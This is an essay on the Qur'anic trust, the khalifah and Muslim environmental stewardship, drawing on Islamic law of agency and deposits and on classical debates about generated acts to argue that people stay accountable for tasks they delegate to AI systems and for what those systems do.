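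Another gap between the two verses is that people in 7:172 acknowledge who their Lord is but do not undertake a task or take anything into their care. That acknowledgment may explain why God's commands bind people who never agreed to them individually, but it cannot count as their agreement to the trust.

Consent therefore looks like a weak foundation for accountability. Al-Maturidi, Ibn al-Qayyim and Ibn Ajiba disagreed about 7:172, but each tied accountability to something available in this life, whether reason, natural disposition or the prophets' message. The jurists' conditions for taklif also concern this life, since they deal with a person's age, sanity and ability. An argument about AI doesn't need the claim that "we accepted the trust". If an engineer's colleagues have warned her about a dangerous fault and she could fix it, she is answerable for leaving it there, regardless of what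 her soul may have agreed to before she was born.

### Does carrying the trust make human beings superior?

Preachers and popular commentaries often read 33:72 as flattering to humans. The Shi'i commentary *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle* says that "Man is superior to the heavens and the earth." It argues that the heavens cannot help worshipping God, while a human being can rise or sink by his own will. It concludes that accepting the trust was man's greatest honour, and that the verse's reproach must be aimed at people who later forgot their own worth.

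Inferring human superiority from the trust requires assuming that whoever takes on a heavier burden ranks higher than whoever declines it. If one builder turns down a contract for a bridge because she doubts that her firm can make it safe, and a rival signs without reading the specifications, the rival has the bigger job, but few people would call him the better builder before the bridge is finished. The heavens behave like the first builder in Ibn Abbas's account, and Adam, who underestimated God's command, is closer to the second. The Shi'i rules on deposits also generally require people to decline a trust they cannot keep.

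Reynolds observes that 7:172 and 33:72 both end pessimistically, 7:172 with the prospect of condemnation and 33:72 with the reproach. In 33:73, God distinguishes between people by their conduct and does not rank the species as a whole. Tlili, in a 2015 excerpt from *Animals in the Qur'an*, argues that status in the Quran depends on spirituality, not on rationality or any other feature that people assume only humans have, which would mean that an obedient mountain could rank above a disobedient man.

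According to WikiShia, most exegetes think the verse praises people who keep the trust and reproaches those who betray it, although a few read even the words "unjust" and "ignorant" as praise. Nadwi thinks the boldness that led humanity to accept the trust also made human progress possible, and he names Noah, Abraham, Mary and others as people who lived up to it. These readings support the more modest claim that humans have an unusual capacity to do both much better and much worse than a mountain, which is a poor reason to assume that they will use powerful machines well.

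### How the trust came to mean khilafah

God mentions a trust in 33:72 and a khalifah in 2:30, but neither verse mentions both. None of the early authorities in Ibn Kathir's list equates the two. Ibn Ashur records the opinion that the trust was God's khilafah on earth, with 2:30 as its proof, but he lists it last among about ten opinions.

Some modern writers make this opinion central. Mawdudi holds that amanah and khilafah describe the same powers, which God granted to human beings and for which they must answer to him. Nadwi also joins the two verses and defines the trust as the responsibility to govern the earth according to God's law. Al-Qahwaji divides the trust into knowledge of God, taklif and succession on earth, so khilafah is only one part of it.

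Naeemi rejects the link because God had already made Adam a khalifah and so cannot have been offering him the same thing again. His objection assumes an order of events that the two verses do not clearly give. A bigger difficulty is that in 33:72 the earth is one of the creatures that refuse the trust, and God does not place it in anyone's care. A reader who knew only this verse would learn that people must answer for something, but would have no reason to think it was the earth.

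In Quran 2:30, God places the khalifah "on earth", which supplies the location missing from 33:72–73. If khalifah means "deputy", 2:30 also supplies authority. The trust passage adds a burden that frightened the mountains and a threat of punishment for people who betray it, both absent from God's announcement to the angels in 2:30. Anyone who reads khalifah as "successor" can still combine the verses, but doing so adds no authority. To conclude that humans are stewards in charge of the earth itself, a reader has to combine the trust with deputyship and then extend the deputy's authority from people to the rest of creation.

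## How the khalifah became a steward of the earth

When al-Razi and al-Qurtubi called Adam God's deputy, they meant that he had authority over people. By the late nineteenth century, many Muslims took the deputy to be humanity as a whole and extended his authority to animals, plants and land. Afif and Setiawan (2026), in *Eco-Relational Khalīfah*, describe this as a transfer in which a caliph's rule over his subjects became human rule over the rest of creation. Tlili adds that some writers extended the title to all Muslims but no further. Environmentalists later kept the wider scope but interpreted the deputy as a caretaker rather than a ruler.

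### A caliphate of everyone

The best-known political writers to use the idea cared more about government than about nature. After the Turkish parliament abolished the caliphate in 1924, Sunni thinkers had to ask who, if anyone, now held authority under God. March, Anjum and colleagues debate one influential answer in a roundtable on Andrew March's book *The Caliphate of Man* (2019). Rashid Rida still wanted a legitimately elected caliph, but later thinkers gave the title to the people. In their theory, God has placed no king, priest or scholar between himself and humanity, so the community as a whole must carry out his law, and rulers are only its agents.

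Mawdudi, who treated amanah and khilafah as the same powers, was one of the most influential of these thinkers. He reserved sovereignty for God and, as the historian Ovamir Anjum observes, defined it so strictly that no human could qualify as sovereign. Mawdudi traced the world's evils to "the domination of man over man", and no dictator can claim the title of khalifah for himself if everyone holds it.

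Sayyid Qutb (1906–1966), an Egyptian writer and commentator on the Quran, described man as a vicegerent on earth, "given dominion over all it contains", and held that material things exist to serve people. He was arguing against materialism, which he thought made people serve production, and he concluded that nobody may degrade a human being for material gain. That conclusion doesn't depend on human dominion over the earth, because a factory owner who works his staff to exhaustion wrongs them whether or not God made the nearby river for human use.

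Afif and Setiawan found similar claims in three other widely read commentaries, by the Iranian ayatollah Makarim Shirazi, the Lebanese jurist Muhammad Jawad Mughniyya and the Indonesian scholar Hamka. Makarim Shirazi wrote that God wanted humans to control the earth and everything in it. Mughniyya held that everything else exists for humanity, and Hamka thought that reason equips people to manage the world. Like Qutb, all three relied on the lesson of the names, arguing that Adam's descendants are fit to rule because he knew what the angels did not. Afif and Setiawan object that a capacity for knowledge does not bring a right to dominate. They are surely correct, since a vet who knows far more about a dog than its owner does has no claim to the dog.

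### From Nasr's lectures to the 2015 declaration

Seyyed Hossein Nasr (born 1933), an Iranian philosopher, gave the first influential diagnosis of the ecological crisis in Muslim environmentalism in lectures at the University of Chicago in 1966. According to Gada's *Islam and Environmental Ethics*, Nasr blamed the damage to nature on a spiritual crisis. He argued that modern science had stripped nature of its symbolic meaning, and that people who saw only matter in it greedily demanded more and more. A year later, the historian Lynn White published a famous article on the historical roots of the ecological crisis.

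White held Christian attitudes largely responsible for the ecological crisis, whereas Nasr blamed a modern outlook that had lost its sense of the sacred. Gada reports that most Muslims have not accepted Nasr's philosophy of nature, and that critics found few practical proposals in it. Nasr also paid little attention to Islamic law, which sets out what people must do.

Others supplied legal arguments for protecting the environment. In 1983 Saudi Arabia's environmental agency and the International Union for Conservation of Nature published a short paper on Islamic principles for conservation, which Mawil Izzi Dien, an Iraqi scholar of Islamic law, helped prepare. Gada calls it the first organised presentation of an Islamic position on environmental protection, though it got little publicity. In his later work Izzi Dien relied on *maslaha*, the public interest, and on a legal maxim that avoiding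 harm takes precedence over gaining benefits. He reasoned that environmental threats can kill more people than any murderer, so removing them is usually worth the loss of some benefits. This argument does not depend on the idea that humans are stewards. He wanted governments to enforce it through legislation.

Fazlun Khalid (born 1932), a Sri Lankan-born British campaigner, took these ideas to teachers and villagers. In *The Rebirth of Islamic Environmentalism*, he recalls that one religious scholar dismissed environmental awareness as nature worship, while another thought that the West had created the problem and should solve it. In 1994 he founded the Islamic Foundation for Ecology and Environmental Sciences. Its teaching materials helped persuade fishermen in Zanzibar to stop using dynamite, which was destroying the coral reefs where the fish spawned. The Zanzibar project revived the *hima*,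 a traditional reserve, at sea and employed an Islamic environmental officer.

In 2015 Khalid and others launched the Islamic Declaration on Global Climate Change with support from the charity Islamic Relief. The declaration described humanity as a caretaker or steward that had nevertheless devastated the earth. It called on rich and oil-producing countries to lead in phasing out greenhouse gas emissions by mid-century.

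### The argument from God's ownership

The case for stewardship starts from the Qur'anic teaching that everything in the heavens and the earth belongs to God (e.g. 4:126). People may use the earth only for a time, since each generation gives way to another. Anyone who uses another's property must keep to the owner's terms, and God forbids spreading corruption on earth. The needs of other creatures also limit what people may do with the earth, because God spread it out for all living things (55:10) and formed animals into communities like human ones (6:38).

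Anyone who believes that God owns everything will find it hard to dispute that his commands limit what people may do with the earth, whatever khalifah means. A tenant may not knock down a wall, even though the landlord never made her his deputy. The limit that comes from other creatures depends on the Qur'anic verses about them. Without those verses, a conscientious steward could treat every animal as his master's livestock and look after it only to keep it productive.

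Many defenders of stewardship also give people an active role that goes well beyond preserving the earth. In Gada's summary, God entrusts human beings with treasures "to manage them, to harness them, to improve and better them", within limits and for sustainable use.

### Tlili's objection and the defenders' reply

Tlili argues that the Quran is centred on God, not humans, and that any being can please God by worshipping and obeying him, whatever its species. In her book, she distinguishes status that a creature earns from status that God supposedly confers on a whole species, and she doubts that such favouritism is compatible with his justice. She thinks the idea of stewardship softens human superiority but does not remove it.

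Tlili also objects on theological grounds. A viceroy stands below his master but above the subjects, which makes him a kind of minor god, and she considers this *shirk*, the sin of associating partners with God. One modern translator, Rashad Khalifa, rendered khalifah in 2:30 as "a temporary God". She also asks what the job involves, whether people are supposed to decide which animals live and which die, and how creation managed "before we were created".

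Some of these objections are stronger than others. Tlili asks why an omnipotent God would need a representative, but Muslims believe that he sends prophets and angels without needing them. She also asks how God could choose a creature he calls unjust. But when God makes David a khalifah, he warns him in the same verse not to follow his own desires, so a khalifah need not be faultless.

The question about the steward's job is much harder to answer. Wolves hunted and forests regrew long before there were people to look after them. Classical jurists also didn't need a theory of stewardship to protect animals. Tlili cites jurists of the Sunni Shafi'i school of law who forbade or discouraged killing a sheep to recover a precious stone it had swallowed, even if somebody would eat the meat. She also sees a correlation between exaggerated ideas of human status and Muslims' worsening treatment of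 nature over the past century or so. But factories and cars spread during the same period, so the correlation is weak evidence that those ideas caused the change.

Defenders reply that a steward is a servant with duties. Gada quotes the philosopher Robin Attfield, for whom human dominion "need not involve domination, recklessness and ruthlessness". In Gada's view, people rank above other creatures because they must account to God, not because they have more power. This is a good answer to the charge that stewardship permits cruelty, but it doesn't resolve Tlili's complaint about rank, since even a kind steward has authority over other creatures.

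A defender could accept that and argue that rank does no harm when it comes with heavy duties. The Islamic part of a Christian–Muslim study by the Laudato Si' Research Institute (2025) begins from the mystical view that all things manifest God's names, and still gives humankind a special rank. But animals cannot take a steward who neglects these duties to court, so until the Day of Judgment their protection depends on other people holding him to account.

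### Al-Mizan and the decision to drop "steward"

*Al-Mizan: A Covenant for the Earth* is a book-length statement named after the balance that God set in creation. It began over dinner at a conference in Rabat in October 2019, when Khalid and officials from the UN Environment Programme and ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, agreed to produce an Islamic resource on protecting the environment. By Khalid's account, twelve scholars and activists wrote it, with Othman Llewellyn, a specialist in Islamic environmental law who works in Saudi Arabia, as lead author. They sent a draft to more than 300 Islamic institutions, and 28 experts, some of them from Al-Azhar, reviewed it. It launched at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi on 27 February 2024.

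Llewellyn and Khalid (2024) introduce *Al-Mizan* as "the collective voice of the Islamic community" on the environment, but they qualify this claim in the glossary. They explain that they chose a less formal Arabic word for "covenant" because they "do not have the authority to make such a treaty" on behalf of Muslims. The document was widely consulted on, so it is a good guide to what many Muslim environmentalists think, but it is not binding on anyone.

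Llewellyn and Khalid largely side with Tlili, whom they thank for her advice, on the meaning of khalifah. They call reading it as God's viceroy, charged with ruling or managing the earth, "a false and dangerous misreading of the term". They find "steward" much closer to the Arabic but reject it because it suggests someone who manages property for "an absent landlord". They translate khalifah as one "entrusted" or "held accountable" on the earth. They derive this accountability largely from human power ("with ability comes responsibility"), so its extent varies with how much a person can do.

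Llewellyn and Khalid define amanah as taking on "moral accountability (taklīf) to God" for beliefs, intentions, actions, and the repercussions of those actions. Including repercussions helps with a difficulty in 33:72, where the earth refuses the trust and God does not hand the earth over to anyone. If people must answer for the effects of their actions, they must answer for damage to the earth, whether or not God placed it in their care. But Llewellyn and Khalid are not consistent about this, since they write elsewhere that God has charged people with the planet's care, which sounds very much like stewardship.

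Most of the duties Llewellyn and Khalid derive are duties of restraint. People are to uphold the rights of other creatures and to protect the earth "from ourselves", which means managing human desires and economies instead of the planet. They must care for every species and for future generations. Llewellyn and Khalid recognise that nobody can foresee all the effects of an action, so they ask for "our honest best" and prayers for forgiveness. When a benefit cannot be gained without similar or greater harm, avoiding the harm takes priority.

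They want governments to enforce these duties because they think appeals to conscience do not work without incentives and enforcement. They also endorse a proposed treaty to phase out fossil fuel production and ask richer countries to consume much less. But the case for the treaty depends partly on questions of economics and diplomacy that the verses about the khalifah and the trust can't settle.

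Replacing "steward" makes a practical difference. Suppose engineers could drain a healthy marsh and grow rice there. Gada's steward may improve what he holds, so he would have to weigh the harvest against the damage. For Llewellyn and Khalid, being a khalifah mostly means not interfering with natural processes, so the engineers would need a strong reason to disturb the marsh at all.

### Sharing the role with nonhumans

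Afif and Setiawan go further and propose treating khalifah as "a distributed pattern of relational responsibilities" involving humans and nonhumans before God, rather than as a fixed attribute of human beings. They draw on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that agency emerges from interactions and does not belong to separate things beforehand. They also point out that modern commentators often treat nature as scenery, although the Quran describes birds and mountains praising God.

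This is a persuasive criticism of those commentators, though Afif and Setiawan examined only four and do not claim to cover all modern interpretation. It is risky as a theory of accountability. When a river floods a new housing estate, the river causes the damage, but only the officials who approved the site can explain themselves or pay compensation. If everything involved shares the responsibility, those officials have an excuse, and a company could make the same excuse about its software. It would be safer to recognise the influence of nonhuman things without treating them as answerable too.

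### Can a recent idea carry authority?

Critics can point out that stewardship became a common reading of khalifah very late, and at a convenient time. In the roundtable with March and colleagues, Anjum compares the political version, the caliphate of man, to a Trojan horse that carried the Western idea of popular sovereignty into Islamic thought. M. Owais Khan, another participant, denies that Sunni doctrine changed at all. He holds that Salafis, who seek a return to the practice of the earliest Muslims, revived a position that Sunnis had rejected and then presented it as Sunni. One could raise a similar suspicion about stewardship, since Western conservation organisations and the United Nations sponsored several texts promoting an Islamic environmental ethic.

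Over about a century, writers have used the same verse to defend popular government, dominion over nature and restraint towards nature. Afif and Setiawan note that modern commentaries tend to give a single meaning where classical ones listed several, so many readers may never learn that the meaning is disputed.

One argument for reinterpretation is that Islamic law has an established method for new problems, *ijtihad*, in which a qualified scholar reasons afresh from the sources. Llewellyn argued in 2003 that environmental law requires it, because old rulings and general principles do not settle detailed modern cases. No medieval jurist, for example, had to decide what people owe to those who will live in a warmer climate. Another argument is that older readings also developed over time. Al-Qurtubi, who used 2:30 to prove that Muslims must appoint a ruler, died more than six centuries after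 the Prophet, so anyone who rejects stewardship simply because it came late would have to reject his reading too.

An idea's authority depends more on its grounds than on its age. "Steward of the earth" has little authority as a translation of khalifah, because the word's usage and most early commentary count against it. But stewardship can also be inferred from God's ownership, the ban on corruption and the claims of other creatures. It can then be as authoritative as those premises, which are much older than the environmental movement. The premises support limits on what people may do to the earth better than they support a mandate to manage it.

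Hoda describes stewardship of the earth as "including technology", which extends the khalifah's office again, to machines. The argument from ownership fits less well here, because engineers build AI systems, whereas only God made the marsh. A believer can reply that the metals, the electricity and the engineers' talents also belong to God. Llewellyn and Khalid's principle is a more direct argument. If accountability grows with the power to affect others, people who build and control powerful AI bear a great deal of it, whether or not they are stewards.

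## Why accountability cannot be passed to someone else

Muslim writers usually hold that people cannot pass their accountability to an AI system that does their work, though those who bear a lot of it may want to. Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, write that intention and accountability "cannot be delegated to machines". Yet Islamic law lets people delegate many acts, including selling a house and even making a marriage contract, so it matters exactly what they cannot delegate.

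### Each soul's own burden

The rule that no soul bears another's burden appears in several Quranic verses. In 35:18, an overloaded soul calls for someone to carry part of its load and gets no help, even from a close relative. In 53:36–39, God traces the rule to the scriptures of Moses and Abraham and adds that people have only what they strive for. In 6:164, the rule follows a statement that whatever a soul earns, it earns to its own account. In 17:15, God also promises not to punish anyone before sending a messenger.

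In the translation that AbuTaleb and colleagues quote, verse 74:38 reads, "Every soul is held in pledge for what it has earned." Lecture notes from Emir Abdelkader University in Algeria connect the Arabic word for "held in pledge" with *rahn*, the legal term for property that a creditor keeps as security for a debt. The verse describes the soul as if it were such property, like a watch held by a pawnbroker.

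Under these verses, a guilty person cannot transfer his guilt to someone else, but the verses don't determine which burdens are his. Suppose a landlord leaves repairs to an assistant, who ignores a gas leak. The landlord could cite 6:164 in his own defence, arguing that the neglect was the assistant's and that no soul bears another's burden.

The hadith about shepherds makes this defence much harder to sustain. In the longer version, recorded by both al-Bukhari and Muslim, the Prophet says that a ruler answers for his people, a man for his household, a woman for her husband's home and a servant for his master's property. These charges overlap. The servant looks after goods belonging to a household for which the master answers, so the master remains answerable too. By the same reasoning, the assistant answers for ignoring the leak, and the landlord answers if he hired a man he knew to be careless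 or never asked whether the repairs were done. The landlord bears his own burden, not the assistant's, just as people who mislead others answer for having misled them (16:25).

### Who can answer at all

Nobody would blame the landlord's assistant if the assistant were four years old, because taklif requires understanding, maturity and some choice in one's actions. In a well-known hadith, the pen that records people's deeds is lifted from a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up and an insane person until he recovers his reason. Children and the insane can still owe debts, however. If a child breaks a window, jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, require compensation from the child's own property.

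God's message must also have reached people before they are accountable, a condition that many theologians based on Qur'an 17:15. Al-Ghazali therefore excused people in distant lands who had never heard of Muhammad, or had heard only lies about him. The Mu'tazila partly disagreed, because they thought reason alone could make people responsible for some duties before any prophet came.

Delegation therefore adds an answerable person only if the delegate meets these conditions. If a shopkeeper leaves the till to an adult employee, both may have to explain a shortage, but if he leaves it to a toddler, only he is answerable. If AbuTaleb and colleagues are right that current AI systems lack will and moral agency, delegating to one also adds no answerable person. Whether an artificial being could ever become a mukallaf is a separate question.

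### The argument, and the objection from agency

The case against passing accountability to an AI system can now be set out in full:

1. Every mukallaf answers for his own acts and for whatever is in his charge.
2. Nobody else can take this answerability over from him.
3. When he delegates a task, he chooses the delegate and gives the instructions himself, and the task remains in his charge.
4. So he still answers for the task after delegating it.
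5. The same is true if he delegates it to an AI system.

Premises 1 and 2 rest on the verses and the hadith. Premise 3 goes beyond them, and the law of agency, or wakala, seems to contradict it. The *Ottoman Majalla*, a civil code that jurists drew from Hanafi law in the 1870s, defines agency as empowering another person, who then "stands in the stead" of the principal. People may appoint agents to buy, sell, rent, settle debts and bring lawsuits. Some liabilities also move to the agent. If he buys goods in his own name, he must pay the seller himself, even if the principal has not yet given him the money. If the principal asks for a ram and the agent brings back a sheep of another kind, the sheep belongs to the agent. If an agent can represent the principal in court and owe a debt on his behalf, why can he not also be held accountable in the principal's place?

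One can reply that performing a task is different from answering for it. An agent takes over the buying and selling, but the examples do not show that the principal escapes responsibility for his own decisions. An agent who has paid the seller can recover the money from the principal, so the principal still pays for what he ordered. The agent has to keep the wrong sheep because he was the one who ignored the instructions.

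The Majalla's rule about young agents shows the separation even more clearly. An agent must be of sound mind and have enough understanding, but need not have reached puberty. A sensible ten-year-old can therefore buy a carpet for a neighbour without being a full mukallaf. The rights under the contract concern the neighbour, not the child, so the neighbour cannot send the merchant to the child for payment.

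An AI system does not qualify as an agent even on these terms, at least in current Twelver Shi'i law. *Islamic Laws*, the collected rulings of the Iraq-based ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, requires both principal and agent to be sane and to enter the agreement intentionally and of their own free will. Software looks more like what the Majalla calls a messenger, who carries words or goods without being a party to the deal. If a debtor sends money with his own messenger and it is lost on the way, the debtor bears the loss. A company would likewise bear the loss if its payment software sent a supplier's money to the wrong account. The comparison is imperfect because a messenger decides nothing, while an AI agent may also choose the supplier. In that respect it is closer to the ten-year-old, but in either case the sender bears the consequences.

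Some tasks must be done in person. According to *Fiqh Muamalat* (2026), a set of study notes on commercial law, nobody can hire another person to pray for him. The duty of prayer requires that person to turn to God himself, so a substitute's prayer would not fulfil it, whereas an agent can sell a horse as well as its owner can. As an exception within worship, most jurists let a proxy perform the pilgrimage to Mecca for someone too ill to travel. According to the notes, forbidden business such as selling alcohol cannot be delegated either. By the same rule, a merchant, who may not cheat his customers himself, may not appoint another person or use software to do it.

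### What the keeper of a deposit owes

Agency is a kind of trust. Hegazy (2008), writing on liability in Islamic finance, lists it among the contracts of trust, as opposed to contracts of guarantee such as sale. The Majalla likewise treats property in an agent's hands as a deposit. The rules on deposits are therefore a good test of premise 3, because a keeper must answer for what he holds and may want to give it to someone else.

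A trust does not need an agreement. According to the Majalla's book on trusts, if the wind blows a neighbour's property into someone's house, the householder holds it on trust although no contract of deposit exists. He has duties towards it whether or not he wanted it. This comparison is useful for readers of 33:72 who worry that nobody alive remembers accepting the trust.

Those duties do not make a keeper liable for every loss. The Hidaya, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, quotes the Prophet as saying that "an honest trustee is not responsible", according to a summary in *Deposit*, an entry based on Hughes's *Dictionary of Islam*. In al-Sistani's rulings on deposits, the keeper must replace lost property if he was careless with it or used it without permission, for example by wearing clothes or riding a horse left in his care. Under the Ottoman code, a keeper who accidentally drops a watch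 owes nothing for it, but he pays if he treads on it. A keeper who charges a fee must also pay for a theft that he could have prevented. So a person can be answerable for a thing, meaning that he must explain what became of it, without owing compensation whenever something goes wrong.

Jurists disagree about whether the keeper may entrust the property to someone else. In the Hidaya, he may entrust it to a member of his own family, but becomes liable if he gives it to a stranger. Nabila, Anggraini and colleagues (2025), in *Wadiah Agreement from the Perspective of Fiqih Muamalah*, report that Maliki jurists also let him use people he trusts, such as his wife, children, servants or paid guards, though not a wife he has just married or an assistant he has just hired. Shafi'is are the strictest, as they expect the keeper to guard the property himself and do not let him hand it even to his wife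 or children unless the owner agrees.

Al-Sistani lets a keeper who has to travel leave the deposit with his family, unless its safety depends on his being there. But in a Shi'i report in Thaqalayn's *Chapter on Deposits (wadi'ah)*, a man wrote to the eleventh imam, Hasan al-Askari, about a keeper who had put a deposit in his neighbour's house, where it was lost. The imam held the keeper liable.

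These jurists disagree about who may guard the property, but none of them lets a keeper escape liability by passing it on without authority. The Ottoman code has the fullest rule. If a keeper hands over the property without permission and the third person's negligence destroys it, the owner may claim from either of them, and a keeper who pays can recover the money from the third person. If the owner approves the transfer, the third person takes the keeper's place.

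This last rule qualifies premise 2, because in property law one person's liability can pass to another if the owner agrees. The rule does not allow someone to shift blame to a machine, since the owner's consent puts another person in the keeper's place, and a machine can neither pay nor explain itself. The rule also does not apply on the Day of Judgment, when people answer to God and, in 35:18, even a close relative does not take on the load.

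Under the Shafi'i rule, an accountant needs a client's permission before uploading the client's records to an AI service. Under the Hidaya's rule, the company that runs the service is a stranger, so if the records leak, the accountant is liable to the client, whatever claim she may have against the company. The Maliki exception for new assistants also suggests being cautious with a newly released AI system, because she has not had time to learn whether it is reliable, just as a keeper has not had time to learn this about a man he hired yesterday.

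### When an agent appoints another agent

The law also limits when an agent may pass work on to someone else. Under the Majalla, an agent may not appoint a sub-agent unless the principal has authorised him to do so or told him to act as he thinks fit. The sub-agent then works for the principal, and keeps his position even if the agent who chose him dies or is dismissed. Al-Sistani also allows the sub-agent to work for the agent instead. In that case, either the principal or the agent can dismiss the sub-agent, and his authority ends when the agent's does.

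The main agent's responsibility also depends on who chose the sub-agent. According to Islamic Finance News' *Appointment of subagent and multiple agents*, the main agent is not responsible for a sub-agent's default if the principal chose the sub-agent, because the main agent had no say in the choice. This implies that an agent who chooses the sub-agent bears more responsibility. IslamicMarkets' *Wakalah operational requirements* reproduces a Malaysian central bank policy under which an Islamic bank acting as agent must obtain the principal's consent before employing a sub-agent.

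Suppose a travel agent gives a client's booking to an AI agent, which starts a second program to handle the payment. Neither program can be a sub-agent in al-Sistani's sense, since neither is a sane person acting of its own free will. The travel agent is the last person in the chain who can answer to the client, however many programs do the work.

It is less clear whether she needed the client's permission. The client hired her partly for her judgement, and a program that picks the flights and the hotel is doing that part of her job. The reason for restricting sub-agents therefore applies to the program, even if the letter of the rule does not, so she should ask. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that AI is only a tool, which may suggest that she needs no more permission than she would to use a calculator. Their view keeps responsibility with people, but it can also make delegation seem more harmless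 than it is.

### Excuses

A person who remains answerable may still have a good excuse, most obviously coercion. In 16:106, God excuses a believer who renounces the faith under compulsion while his heart remains firm. Jurists did not extend this to murder. They generally held that a man who kills an innocent person to save his own life has sinned. They disagreed about whether he, the person who threatened him, or both should face retaliation, but they never held the weapon responsible. An employee whose boss threatens to fire her unless she switches on an unsafe AI system has a much weaker excuse than a man threatened with death. Even if the threat reduces her blame, her boss is to blame for making it.

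Ignorance excuses people to the extent that they could not have known better. Jurists traditionally made allowances for a new convert who did not know that wine was forbidden, but not for someone who had grown up among Muslims and could easily have asked. Similarly, a customer cannot be expected to discover a hidden defect in an AI product, but a manager who has the test results on her desk and chooses not to read them cannot plead ignorance.

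Reliance on an expert is the hardest excuse to assess, because responsibility does seem to move to the expert. The Quran tells people to ask those who know (16:43), and in a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection, if someone receives a fatwa that was given without knowledge, the sin falls on the person who gave it. This is compatible with 6:164, however, because the mufti does not take over the questioner's guilt. He sinned by answering a question he was not competent to answer, and the questioner has an excuse because he trusted the mufti in good faith.

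When the advice comes from software, the user can still say that it was reasonable to rely on it, and sometimes it will have been, if the system had a long record of accuracy on similar questions. But the program cannot sin by answering without knowledge, so any blame beyond the user's belongs to other people, such as a vendor who advertised the system as reliable despite knowing that it was not. If everybody took proper care, there may be no one to blame, as when the keeper accidentally drops the watch. AbuTaleb and colleagues are stricter with users, and hold that whoever uses an AI system's output has the burden of verifying it. That seems right for a preacher who quotes a hadith from a chatbot to his congregation, but it is too much to ask of a passenger who follows the directions on a station screen.

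### Does the work have to be done by hand?

Razzaq and Razzaq draw two practical conclusions from human accountability. The first is that decisions should remain traceable to human agents. This follows quite directly, because people cannot account for a decision if nobody can find out who authorised the system that made it. The second is that people should not delegate morally weighty decisions entirely to machines, since doing so undermines intention and accountability. The burden verses do not support this second conclusion. A charity director who lets software sort applications for aid has to answer for the results, but so does a director who gives them to a clerk, and nobody thinks that 6:164 forbids delegating the work to a clerk.

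The appeal to intention is more promising, though it covers less than Razzaq and Razzaq want. Intention is part of what makes prayer valid, which is one reason a substitute cannot pray for someone else. Sorting applications does not depend on intention in this way, since a hungry family gets the same food whether or not the person who read its form was sincere.

Showing that a person must do a task himself requires a reason that concerns the task, such as the nature of prayer or a Shafi'i keeper's duty to guard the deposit personally. For AI, the most relevant reason is often competence. In al-Sistani's rulings, a person must not become an agent for work he cannot do, so an honest human agent turns the job down. Software has no such duty, so the director has to judge for herself whether the system can do the work before she gives it the applications. She should not use it if she finds that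 it often overlooks families in need, but if it overlooks fewer of them than her clerk does, its competence is a reason to let it sort the applications.

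## What makers answer for when their creations act unexpectedly

AI agents sometimes do things that nobody intended or expected. When that happens, their developers seem able to defend themselves with the rule that no soul bears another's burden. They can say that they wrote the code and chose the training data but did not commit the harmful act. The principle that people answer for the tasks they delegate is not enough to rebut this defense, because nobody delegated the harmful act.

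Muslim theologians argued over a similar problem in the ninth century. An archer shoots at a man and dies while the arrow is in the air, and the arrow then kills the man. The archer seems the obvious killer, but he is already dead and unable to act when the killing happens.

### The dead archer

The theologians discussed such cases under *tawallud*, or generation, in which an act produces further effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* gives the example of a man who hits someone and puts him in a coma. He directly produces his choice and the movement of his arm, and he generates the coma by producing its cause. The Mu'tazila thought God would be unjust to punish people for events they were not the source of, so they held that the attacker was the source of the coma and alone responsible for it.

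Abu al-Hudhayl, a leading Mu'tazili in Basra, held that the killing is the archer's act. Watt's *Free Will and Predestination in Early Islam* explains that, on this view, a person wills an act in one moment and it occurs in the next, when he may already have lost all power to do anything. Even death, then, need not prevent an act from being his. By the same reasoning, a team that finished training a model in spring cannot disown what the model does in July just because the team has moved on to other work. But al-Ash'ari's tenth-century survey of theological opinions reports that Abu al-Hudhayl counted a generated effect as a person's act only if the person knew how it came about, as with the pain from a blow. Developers often cannot explain how a model arrived at an output, so this condition might release them from responsibility for it.

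Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir, the reputed founder of the Mu'tazili school of Baghdad, was much less cautious. He held that whatever a person's act generates is also that person's act. If A hits B, even B's knowledge that A hit him is A's act, which Watt considers excessive. Al-Iskafi, a later member of the school, defined a generated effect as one that lies outside the agent's intention. His definition fits the unexpected acts of AI better than the example of the archer, who meant to kill.

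Other theologians denied that the killing was the archer's act. Mu'ammar, who had taught Bishr, held that things behave according to their own natures, so a thrown stone's flight is the act of the stone, and the swelling is the act of the body it hits. Medieval catalogues of sects, mostly by opponents of the Mu'tazila, report that Thumama ibn Ashras thought generated effects have no agent at all. He reasoned that the killing had no agent because a dead man cannot act and nobody may attribute evil to God. Salih Qubba did attribute the stone's flight to God, and added that God might choose not to create it.

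The Ash'aris held that God creates every event, including human acts. In their view, people "acquire" their acts through a power that God creates in them, and al-Ghazali argued that even this power causes nothing. He still distinguished a deliberate movement from a tremor, and that distinction leaves a person something to answer for. Ash'aris generally confined acquisition to a person's own body. On that view, an archer acquires the movement of his fingers on the string but not the arrow's flight or the victim's death, which are God's creation.

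Thumama's argument is weak, because a man who posts a threatening letter and dies before it arrives has still threatened someone. Mu'ammar's view is more useful for thinking about AI, since a model's behaviour depends on its internal makeup. But developers give a model many of its tendencies through training, whereas a man who throws a stone did not give it its nature. The Ash'ari position still allows people to be found guilty, though it sounds as if it would acquit everyone. An Ash'ari judge could convict an archer who survived, because God has forbidden people to shoot each other and this archer acquired the act of shooting.

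### Answering for what other people do next

The Quran also holds people accountable for more than their direct acts. In 16:25, those who lead others astray carry their own burdens in full and some of the burdens of the people they misled. In 29:12, unbelievers tell believers, "Follow our way, and we will bear your sins." God answers that they will not bear any of those sins, and adds in 29:13 that they will carry other burdens along with their own.

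Verses 29:12 and 29:13 look contradictory, and both have to fit with the verses on each soul's own burden. The usual solution comes from a hadith in Muslim's collection. Destitute visitors had come to Medina, and the Prophet asked people to help them. One man brought a bag so heavy that he could hardly carry it, and others then gave too. The Prophet said that whoever starts a good practice receives its reward and the reward of everyone who follows it, and whoever starts a bad practice bears its burden and the burden of everyone who follows it, without reducing the followers' own reward or burden.

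On this view, each person bears the guilt for his own acts, and none of it transfers to anyone else. If a dairyman teaches ten apprentices to water down the milk, each apprentice answers for cheating his own customers, and the dairyman answers for having taught them. His guilt grows with every bottle they sell, even after he retires or dies. In another well-known hadith, the son of Adam who committed the first murder bears a share of the guilt for every unjust killing since, because he began the practice.

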